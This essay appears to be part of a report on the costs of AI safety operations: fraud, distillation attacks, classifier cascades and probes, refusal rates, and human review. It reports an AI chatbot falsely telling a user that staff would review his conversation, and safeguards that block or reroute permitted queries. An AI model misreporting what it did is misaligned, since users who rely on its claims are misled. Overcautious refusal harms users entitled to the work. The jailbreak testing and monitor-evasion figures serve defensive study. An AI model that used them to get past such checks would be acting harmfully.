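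Learning to detect fraud is mostly a fixed cost, so it favours larger services. Suppose a detection tool costs $500,000 a year and halves the fraud that reviewers miss. A shop with 10 million orders would save only $375,000, so it shouldn't buy the tool, but a shop ten times as large would save $3.75 million. With the tool, the larger shop's total fraud cost would be $14.25 million, about eight times the smaller shop's, which gives an elasticity of 0.91. Criminals may target the larger shop more, but at the same review rate, its fraud rate would have to rise from 0.5% to about 0.93% before the elasticity reached 1.

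Small companies can buy some of this advantage. Stripe's *Abuse prevention* advertises a detection model trained on patterns from millions of businesses. A new shop that uses it benefits from what the model learned from attacks on other businesses, and the payments company then holds part of the economy of scale.

### Fraud that uses up computing

Software companies' high margins let them tolerate fraud, but AI providers can tolerate less of it because every prompt costs them money to answer. A fraudulent user who pays nothing has no reason to stop, and will often use an account to its limit.

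AI providers publish little about what fraud prevention costs them, so most figures come from Stripe, which sells them fraud protection and has an interest in showing that the problem is large. In *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, Lin and Wang say that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive free trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, and that AI companies are a main target. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted a statement that free-trial abuse had "more than doubled" in six months. These numbers may count different things, and a better detector finds more abuse even when abuse hasn't increased.

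About 7% of sign-ups at AI companies that use Stripe come from people who repeatedly open accounts to collect free credits, according to Every's interview *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*. Bad actors of all kinds account for one in six attempted sign-ups, according to Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*.

Stripe's new tool blocked more than 550,000 trials at four AI businesses in its first two months and prevented an estimated $4.4 million in losses, or about $8 a trial, according to daily.dev's *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*. If each of the 1.1 billion fake accounts Facebook acted on in the last quarter of 2025 had cost that much, the total would have been $8.8 billion, more than Meta spent on all its safety work in 2023. Facebook can catch many fake accounts minutes after they open because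 they have used almost no resources by then, but an AI provider has to catch them before they start using the model.

Costs can be much higher than $8. *Stripe Sees AI Firms Scale 3x Faster Amid Compute Theft Fraud*, an online summary of a Stripe executive's remarks, describes a large AI company that spent $25 on computing for each trial and turned only 4% of trials into paying customers, so each customer cost $625. Fortune describes a Stripe client, perhaps the same one, whose conversion rate rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 after it blocked fraudulent accounts. At $25 a trial, the cost per customer would fall to $75. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, the company must have blocked 88% of its trials. That is far above the one-in-six average, so Stripe probably chose an extreme case because it was striking.

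Computing costs change how suspicious a provider should be. Suppose a genuine trial user is worth $20 to the provider on average, after the cost of the trial. If p is the chance that a sign-up is abusive and c is the computing an abuser would use, refusing the sign-up pays when

p × c > (1 − p) × $20

| Computing an abuser would use | Refuse if the chance of abuse exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | 99.5% |
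| $8 | 71% |
| $25 | 44% |

A service with negligible computing costs should refuse only sign-ups that are almost certainly abusive, while one that gives away $25 of computing should refuse even some that are more likely genuine than not. Services with more generous trials therefore turn away more genuine users as well as losing more to theft.

Instead of refusing a user, a provider can ask for a code sent to a phone number. McKenzie notes that this makes large-scale fraud expensive, because numbers cost money. But the check has to cost the attacker more than the account is worth. If a thief can resell $8 of computing for $4, a $1 phone number won't deter them. The provider could also cut the free allowance, but that makes the trial less attractive to real customers.

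Providers also lose money on paid accounts. When a cardholder disputes a subscription bought with a stolen card, the provider loses the payment and can't recover the computing already used. Some customers run up thousands of dollars of use on a 30-day invoice and never pay, according to the summary of the Stripe executive's remarks. Stripe and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, are backing systems that charge customers as they use the service, which would keep unpaid bills from building up.

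Resellers of access are harder to stop because they treat banned accounts as a running cost. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through networks of fraudulent accounts. Chinese AI laboratories used these services for distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned, according to The Hacker News (2026).

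At a hypothetical 3 cents per exchange, the computing would have cost $480,000, or $20 per account. Some of the accounts may have paid for their use, in which case Anthropic's main loss was the training material that competitors obtained. Labour would add little, since a one-minute review of all 20,000 accounts would cost £7,000 to £13,000 at Ofcom's wage rates. Finding the accounts is harder because each may look ordinary on its own, and linking them requires engineers and data that a small provider may not have.

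The number of honest users is a poor guide to how much of this abuse a provider should expect. In one campaign, the laboratory responsible moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release because it was after the model's abilities. The sales method matters too. AI startups that let anyone sign up for a free trial face ten times as many abuse attempts as companies that sell AI to large businesses, according to Endigest's *Analyzing first-party fraud trends*, a summary of a Stripe post.

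Young companies can face large-scale fraud almost immediately. Stripe says it blocked 3.3 million risky sign-ups in a single month for eight fast-growing AI businesses, an average of more than 400,000 each. PayPal, by contrast, already had hundreds of millions of accounts to learn from during the years its loss rate fell. An AI startup with a popular model and a free trial may have to build or rent strong defences while it has few paying customers to share the cost.

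## The computing cost of screening AI conversations

An AI provider that blocks fraudulent sign-ups still doesn't know what its accepted users will do. To find out, it can screen every exchange, meaning a user's prompt and the model's answer. The provider's computers process the prompt and generate the answer, so it has all the text and can stop an answer partway through.

An AI provider can afford to check everything because it already pays for computing on every token, and a check that uses a hundredth as much computing adds only 1% to the bill. The cost of screening therefore grows with the number of tokens rather than the number of users. A social network, by contrast, spends almost nothing on hosting a post, so spending 2 cents to check each one with a language model would multiply the cost of running the service.

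### How a cascade lowers the cost

The usual measure of this cost is overhead, the computing that goes on checks as a share of the computing that goes on answers. Checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one that answers could double the bill, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A cascade avoids most of that expense. Its overhead is

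overhead = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check and c₂ the cost of the costlier one, both as shares of the cost of answering, and f is the flag rate of the cheap check. Suppose the cheap check costs 0.5% as much as answering, and the costlier one costs 25% as much but sees only 2% of traffic. The overhead is 0.5% + 2% × 25%, or 1%. The table varies this example.

| Cost of cheap check | Traffic passed on | Cost of costlier check | Overhead |
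|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap check | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 25% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 25% | 3% |
| 5% | 2% | 25% | 5.5% |

When the first check sends 10% of traffic to the second, more compute-intensive check, the second accounts for five-sixths of the computing overhead, so making the first check more precise would save the most. When the first check alone adds 5% overhead, its precision hardly matters, and the provider needs a first check that uses less computing.

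A flag from the cheap check need not inconvenience the user, because it only sends the exchange to the more expensive check. The provider can therefore set the cheap check to flag generously, which helps because the expensive check can't catch harmful exchanges that the cheap one lets through. If each check catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, together they catch about 90%.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a cascade of fixed rules, a simple statistical classifier that runs on ordinary processors, and a small neural network that needs a graphics chip. The statistical classifier settled 80% of the prompts that resembled its training data, and the cascade cost as little as one-fifth as much as running the neural network on every prompt. That matches the formula for a first check that uses almost no compute and sends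 20% of traffic to the next check. But the classifier confidently labeled 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources as harmless, so the neural network never checked them. The formula doesn't account for missed attacks, so low overhead can reflect either efficient screening or a failure to catch harmful prompts.

### What Anthropic's checks have cost

Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), had no cascade. It used one language model to check prompts and another to check answers as the main model wrote them. Both were trained on thousands of sample conversations, which another model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of request. The system was meant to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical weapons through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's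 safeguards. With screening, it refused more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% without. Screening added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the share of real queries refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic has since replaced that design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the old system with newer settings and compared it with three successors. Paid testers attacked all four systems.

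| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious breaches per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Cascade with a probe as the cheap check | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The breach rates matter because a provider could cut costs by checking less carefully. Here the cost fell by more than 96% and protection seems to have improved, although the rate for the final design is based on a single breach in 198,000 attempts.

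The two-stage cascade gives a first test of the formula. Its smaller check was about a third of the size and cost of the larger one, and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the larger check on all traffic would cost 1 unit, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of which comes from the smaller check. Cunningham and colleagues reported the same share. Most of the remaining cost therefore came from running even a small language model on every exchange, and the next design removed that model.

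### How a probe reuses computation

To produce each token, a model passes the text through dozens of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses these numbers to choose the next token, and they normally have no other use. A probe is a very small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Engineers set the weights by training the probe on activations from harmful and harmless conversations.

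A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses the work the main model has already done to interpret the text. For a mid-size open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

A probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, so a single alarming word should not trigger it. Anthropic's probe therefore averages its scores over a run of tokens. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, it performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they made different mistakes. In the final design, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system then uses a weighted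 average of both scores to decide on those exchanges.

This design is a harder test of the formula. If the two-stage cascade's 27.8 points equal 0.43 units, running the more compute-intensive check on all traffic would use about 64 points. Running it on 5.5% of traffic, after a probe that uses no extra compute, would use 3.5 points, which matches the published figure.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total cost of screening at about 1% of computing costs when the system guards Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. This implies that the more expensive check costs about 18% as much as an answer from Opus. The system would cost the same to run with a smaller model, so the overhead would rise to about 5% for a model that costs a fifth as much to run. Providers of cheaper models therefore face a higher percentage overhead unless they also use smaller checks.

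Probes also favour companies that run their own models. A developer who builds a product on another company's model normally receives only the text, so it has to pay for a separate classifier or rely on the provider's checks.

### Google's and OpenAI's figures

Google DeepMind has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues at the lab describe probes that read only the user's prompt. The system relies on a probe's score when it is very high or very low, and otherwise uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model.

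At one setting, the system sends 8% of prompts to Flash and makes fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. By the formula, it costs about a twelfth as much as having Flash check everything. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, which implies sending Flash about 2% of prompts. The error bars are wide, so the accuracy ranking is less certain than the cost saving.

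Cyberattacks are difficult to screen for because people defending a network ask many of the same questions as people attacking it. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, and it missed 8.6% of plain attack requests. Flash's corresponding rates were 0.3%, 14.1% and 8.6%. When choosing thresholds, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are so rare.

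OpenAI uses more computing than Anthropic on some of its checks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that reads a written policy and reasons step by step about whether an exchange breaks it. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant exchanges. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing, which adds about 19% to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the product. The 16% peak isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1% for text, because OpenAI also checks images and video while the model is generating them.

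A reasoning model costs more per check than a classifier, but changing its rules costs less. OpenAI can update Safety Reasoner's policy in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier. Lower fixed costs and higher variable costs suit a new product with little traffic and unsettled rules better than a mature one. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform the open version of its reasoning model.

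List prices give a rough idea of what such a check costs relative to an answer. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists the smaller open version at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the most capable models on sale, costs $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Suppose a user sends 2,000 tokens and gets 500 back, and the checker reads both plus a 1,000-token policy and writes 200 tokens of reasoning. The answer then costs 4.5 cents and the check 0.03 cents, which adds 0.7% without any cascade. If the answering model cost a twentieth as much as Fable, the same check would add 14%.

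### Wider coverage and new models

These low figures apply to a small set of severe harms. Anthropic's early-2026 system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's probes cover cyberattacks. Fraud, harassment and self-harm all need their own checks. Adding a probe for each subject takes almost no compute, but every subject sends more traffic to the more compute-intensive check. If ten subjects each sent 5.5% of traffic to a check that used 18% as much compute as answering, the overhead would be about 10%. Common subjects would add more overhead than rare ones, because more harmless conversations resemble them.

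Each new model also brings a fixed cost. A probe is trained on one model's activations, so engineers have to retrain it when the model changes, and testers have to attack the new system. Anthropic invited 405 people to test its first classifiers, offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across its questions, and recorded more than 3,000 hours of attempts. Testing the 2026 system took about 1,700 hours, which would cost about $170,000 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. If screening costs 1% of what a provider spends on answering, a provider that spends $1 billion a year on answering would pay $10 million for screening, far more than for a round of testing. A provider that spends $10 million a year would pay $100,000 for screening, less than for a round of testing.

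Training a probe can also be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as on short ones. They avoided most of that cost with new probe designs that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

A provider also has to keep its checks on for all of its traffic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. At a hypothetical 3 cents per exchange, the answers would have cost about $4 million. Screening them would have added about $40,000 at 1% overhead, or just under $1 million at the old rate of 23.7%. Saving computing is therefore an unlikely reason for the gap.

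### Refusals as a cost

Anthropic says its newer classifiers refuse 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original system. Much of that drop probably came from better tuning, because the original design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals affects many people. Suppose a provider answers a billion queries a day at 1 cent each. Screening that adds 1% to that cost comes to $100,000 a day, and wrongly refusing 0.05% of queries turns away 500,000 a day. If each wrongful refusal costs the provider 20 cents in future profit because some users leave, the refusals cost as much as the screening. At a refusal rate of 5%, losing 0.2 cents per refusal would cost as much as the screening.

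Intervention rates near 5% are realistic for the most capable models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and strict limits on cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its safeguards fired "something like 5% of the time". That is a hundred times the rate of the January system, but an intervention usually does less damage than a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation normally switches to one of the company's less capable Opus models.

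Independent benchmark tests measured how that switch affects performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those that went to Opus, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI. Its overall score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted and that this lowered the score by less than a point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell much more, from 93% to 56%.

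The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic knowingly accepted this cost. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In the weeks after launch, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, consulted experts, generated new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. Biology-related switches then fell by about 85%. In September, Fable 5.1 cut cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by about 60% per session. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities.

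More capable models can raise the rate again. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its stronger cyber abilities, and its safeguards still intervene more often than those on the less capable Opus 5. A provider may therefore have to improve its classifiers with each generation to keep refusals steady.

Interventions also use computing. When a classifier blocks Fable, an Opus model has to read the conversation again before it can answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, customers pay for the Opus answer and for any tokens Fable streamed before the block, but they get a credit for the stored context that Opus can't reuse. If the block comes before any output, Anthropic charges for the request only in biology, model development and distillation, where it says false positives are rarest. It charges nothing in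 other categories, so classifier errors there cost it money.

### Cost per user

Screening takes up a roughly constant share of computing as traffic grows, and that share falls when engineers find a cheaper design. Between redesigns, screening cost therefore rises roughly in proportion to tokens, an elasticity close to 1. Its elasticity with respect to users depends on how much each person uses the service.

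Anthropic's prices give an indirect measure of how much heavier agentic work is than ordinary use. An agent rereads earlier material at every step, and the provider charges less for these tokens because it has stored the computation. In September 2026 Anthropic cut that charge by 75%, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, and estimated that bills would fall by about 25% for typical work and up to 45% for highly agentic work. Reread tokens must therefore have made up about a third of a typical bill and up to 60% of a highly agentic one. At the 60% share, a dollar bought about 600,000 reread tokens and at most 40,000 others, which cost $10 or more per million. That is a ratio of at least 15 to 1, compared with at least 5 to 1 for typical work.

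A separate classifier can store its work just as the main model does, so re-reading need not raise screening costs in proportion. But when a more compute-intensive check first runs on a long conversation, it has to read all of it. Fable's checks also cover everything the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memories, so a short request can bring in a lot of text to screen.

Suppose a chat user costs a provider $1 a month in computing and a heavy agent user costs $100. At a 1% overhead, screening costs 12 cents a year for the chat user and $12 for the agent user. The latter is almost ten times the $1.25 per user that Meta spent on all its safety work in 2023. Monitoring an agent's actions as well as what it reads and writes would add to these costs, as would paying people to review flagged chats.

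Suppose a provider's users double while tokens per user triple. At a constant overhead, screening costs rise sixfold, an elasticity of 2.6 with respect to users. If the provider also cut its overhead from 23.7% to 1%, screening costs would fall by about three-quarters. It couldn't repeat a saving that large, because only the 1% overhead would be left to cut.

Cheaper hardware could still make wider coverage affordable. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) estimates that a chip designed by the authors' company could run a small model on 690 times less energy than a current Nvidia processor and return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, and the company has an interest in the result. Even a much smaller gain would help a provider that wants to run ten checks instead of one.

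## Human review of dangerous AI conversations

Software can automatically block a request for weapon instructions, but it has more trouble telling whether a user who writes about killing an ex-partner is planning a crime, drafting a novel or venting. AI providers therefore pay people to read some conversations, which costs far more per case than running a classifier.

### From a flag to the police

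According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching to analyse what ChatGPT users write and how their accounts behave. When this software flags an account or conversation, a trained reviewer reads the exchange and the conversation around it, and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer may dismiss the case, find a rule violation or pass the case on for closer examination.

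If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI usually takes no further action, even when the ban is for violence.

Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts when a case is difficult. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps the criteria flexible because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a means and a time.

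Each stage of review handles fewer cases than the one before and probably spends longer on each. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 flagged cases in a quarter at ten minutes each, investigators spend five hours on each of the 2,000 most worrying, and the company reports 200 to the police. The work would take about 26,700 hours, or 51 full-time staff. Investigations would cover only 2% of cases but take up 37% of that time, raising the average time per flagged case from ten minutes to sixteen. Only the number of police reports resembles a published figure, since OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

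### Why private chats are harder to review

Facebook's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that other users had reported. A conversation with an AI model usually has no other reader, so the provider finds only what it searches for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material while ChatGPT was offering to help users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. They weren't yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress, and the company didn't see how common such conversations were.

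Users can report ChatGPT's answers themselves, but that may achieve little. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent complaints through OpenAI's EU reporting form. Twenty reports from one invented user are a small sample, and the result is consistent with a true response rate as high as 25%. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, believed he had already raised the alarm. ChatGPT had generated messages telling him that OpenAI staff would review his conversation as a serious incident, although it had no way to alert them, according to Fortune (2025).

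An AI provider also can't rank conversations by view count, because a private chat has an audience of one. In the Twitter simulation, a target based on exposure cost about half as much as one based on the number of hateful tweets, but an AI provider can't make that saving. It has to rank conversations by how severe and how imminent the harm seems, which it can only estimate.

AI conversations also take longer to read than tweets. The simulated Twitter reviewers spent 36 seconds on each tweet. Brooks's exchanges with ChatGPT totaled about a million words, which would take someone reading 240 words a minute about 70 hours. Few conversations are that long, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged message can easily misjudge it, because warning signs may appear only across several conversations.

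OpenAI has built summaries that carry safety-related context from one conversation to another, so that ChatGPT can respond more carefully. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI found that the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Similar summaries could help reviewers get through cases faster. But an error that makes a ChatGPT reply slightly worse could do much more damage in a report to the police, so reviewers would still have to check the original conversations in serious cases.

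Privacy limits who may read the chats. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These rules make it harder to hand the work to large outside firms, as Meta did with much of its moderation, but they don't rule out contractors. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, put the number of contractors in the hundreds. They weren't doing safety review, so an estimate of its cost shouldn't include them, but their existence suggests that privacy alone doesn't keep a review team small.

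Wrongly flagging a private chat also does more harm than wrongly flagging a public post, because the moderator may read about an illness or a marriage that the user has discussed with nobody else.

### How many reviewers a billion users would need

OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies that share to 900 million users and gets 1.35 million people a week. At the same rate, a billion users would include 1.5 million such people a week.

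If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of them, the work would take 250,000 hours a week, or 6,250 reviewers working 40 hours each. At Ofcom's wage rates, the reviewers would cost £260 million to £507 million a year, or 26 to 51 pence per user. Ten minutes is an assumption. The company would need 375 reviewers at the Twitter simulation's 36 seconds, or 37,500 at an hour per person.

OpenAI mostly relies on the model to handle these conversations. In 2025 it said that ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States, while conversations about harming others go to "a small team" of reviewers. The reviewer numbers above therefore estimate what a different policy would cost, not what OpenAI spends.

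The estimate also assumes that software could identify exactly the 1.5 million people at risk. In practice it would miss some of them and flag other people by mistake. The company would choose the balance between these errors by setting a threshold, the score above which the software passes a case to a person. The table uses invented accuracy figures for a billion weekly users and assumes ten minutes per case.

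| Threshold | At-risk users flagged | Other users wrongly flagged | Cases a week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 20% | 0.001% | 310,000 | 1,300 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 850,000 | 3,500 |
| Loose | 80% | 0.1% | 2.2 million | 9,200 |
| Very loose | 95% | 1% | 11.4 million | 47,500 |

The loosest threshold requires about 37 times as many reviewers as the strictest for the same number of users. The last step, from the loose to the very loose threshold, is the most expensive. It reaches another 225,000 people at risk but adds 9.2 million cases, so only one additional case in 41 involves someone at risk. At that threshold, staff would also read the chats of about ten million people a week who had shown no sign of suicidal planning.

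If the threshold for human review and the share of users at risk stayed constant, the number of reviewers would grow almost in proportion to users (an elasticity close to 1). A company could raise the threshold to keep its staff constant while its users doubled, but users at risk would then be less likely to reach a human reviewer.

A language model could check flagged conversations again before people review them. If it forwarded one in ten, the loose threshold would require about 920 reviewers instead of 9,200. But anyone at risk whose conversation the model wrongly cleared would not get human review.

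The 0.15% estimate is uncertain because it measures something so rare. If OpenAI had wrongly counted one user in every 2,000, a third of the 1.5 million would be mistakes.

### A small team with a long queue

OpenAI has very few people searching through millions of ChatGPT messages, and they can't keep up with the disturbing material, according to *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism foundation. One reviewer, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI itself referred to a small team in 2025, which supports the claim about size, but the claim that reviewers fell behind rests on the investigation.

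A small team could soon fall behind, even with a strict threshold for which cases it reviews. Fifty reviewers who spent ten minutes on each case could examine 12,000 cases a week. For a service with a billion users, that is one case for every 83,000 users, and it would cover less than 1% of the people who show signs of suicidal planning.

A backlog matters more in reviewing dangerous AI conversations than in most moderation. Reviewing a harmful post late does little harm if few people are still seeing it, but a late review of a conversation in which someone plans an attack can be worthless. A team that handles such cases needs enough spare capacity to read each one soon after it arrives. Without spare capacity, waits lengthen quickly, as in Facebook's Texas queue.

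In the best-known failure of this kind, however, OpenAI had already found the user. In June 2025 it banned an account linked to the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but it didn't tell the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Days later, OpenAI published a description of its process that didn't mention the shooting.

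Hiring more reviewers would not by itself have closed that gap, because it came from the decision about what to report. Lowering the threshold for referrals would cost OpenAI little, since its staff would already have read the chats. Most of the burden would fall on the police and users. If a provider banned 10,000 accounts a quarter for violence and reported all of them instead of 200, the police would receive fifty times as many cases, probably with a much smaller share of real threats.

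### What the referral count leaves out

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter. If ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, that is one referral for every 4.5 million. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of the arrests that followed. Without an earlier count, nobody outside the company can calculate how referrals grow with users.

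A second count of police referrals wouldn't show why the number had changed. Referrals could rise because a larger share of users are dangerous, because ChatGPT has more users, because OpenAI has hired more reviewers, or because it became more willing to call the police after Tumbler Ridge. Separating these causes would also require the number of flags, reviews and investigations.

OpenAI cited a Brazilian case as an example of a useful referral. Over two months, a 36-year-old farmer allegedly discussed with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so police must have detained him around 20 June. OpenAI therefore made this referral before the third quarter began, so it can't be one of the 200 referrals.

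The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his queries without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had to judge the threat without the replies, which OpenAI expects its own reviewers to consider.

Authorities also ask OpenAI for user data. From July to December 2025, they made 309 requests, not counting national security requests, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209. Most requests were for account details such as names and payment records, and 75 were for the content of conversations. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. Fewer than two requests a day is a small legal workload. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would send the police about 400 cases in six months, more than the 309 requests counted above.

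OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months. According to Rijo, the company hasn't committed to publishing account bans, automatically ended chats or referrals by country. Large social platforms must give more detail under the DSA, including how many moderators they employ and how many decisions they reverse after complaints.

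### Child exploitation reports

Reports of child exploitation far outnumber police referrals. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose 79-fold, to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The company told WIRED that the rise was due to its expanded capacity to review reports, the growing popularity of its products and the addition of image uploads to more of them.

A provider must report the abuse material it learns of, so the number of reports it files depends partly on how much it can review. A provider that had no reviewers would file fewer reports and have lower costs, but there would be no less abuse. At Ofcom's figure of £60 to £180 of labour per report, OpenAI's 75,027 reports would have cost £4.5 million to £13.5 million. The true cost is probably lower, because Ofcom divided the moderators' whole workload by UK reports alone.

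Better detection can reduce reviewers' work without missing more abuse. OpenAI already used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety group, and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. In November 2026 it released its own image classifier, one of several measures described in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

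If the old tool flagged 100,000 images, 20,000 of them abusive, the new one would flag 52,000 and find the same 20,000. Reviewers would look at 32,000 harmless images instead of 80,000. Review costs would fall by almost half, with no change in the number of users or the amount of abuse.

Results from two other AI companies that tested the classifier allow a rough comparison of how much review its flags require. Reviewers at fal, which runs image and video models for developers, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, so they examined about 1.4 flags for each one confirmed. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The companies counted different things, since fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags and invideo AI's counts bans, which are a separate decision from confirming an image.

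OpenAI offers the classifier free to vetted organisations that can review flagged material and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST offers free software for both tasks. A small provider can therefore avoid most of the fixed cost of detection but still has to pay someone to review the images.

### Automatic pauses and parental alerts

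OpenAI is also letting software act without waiting for a reviewer. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Users who try to find child abuse material will see a warning and lose the conversation and access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities.

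Pausing a user's access costs almost nothing, and correcting mistaken pauses is cheap too. Suppose software wrongly paused one user in 100,000 each week. With a billion users, that would be 10,000 people. If a fifth of them appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, eight reviewers could handle the work. The 8,000 who didn't appeal would lose access for a while. A pause may also push a dangerous user to another AI service, where OpenAI can no longer see the warning signs.

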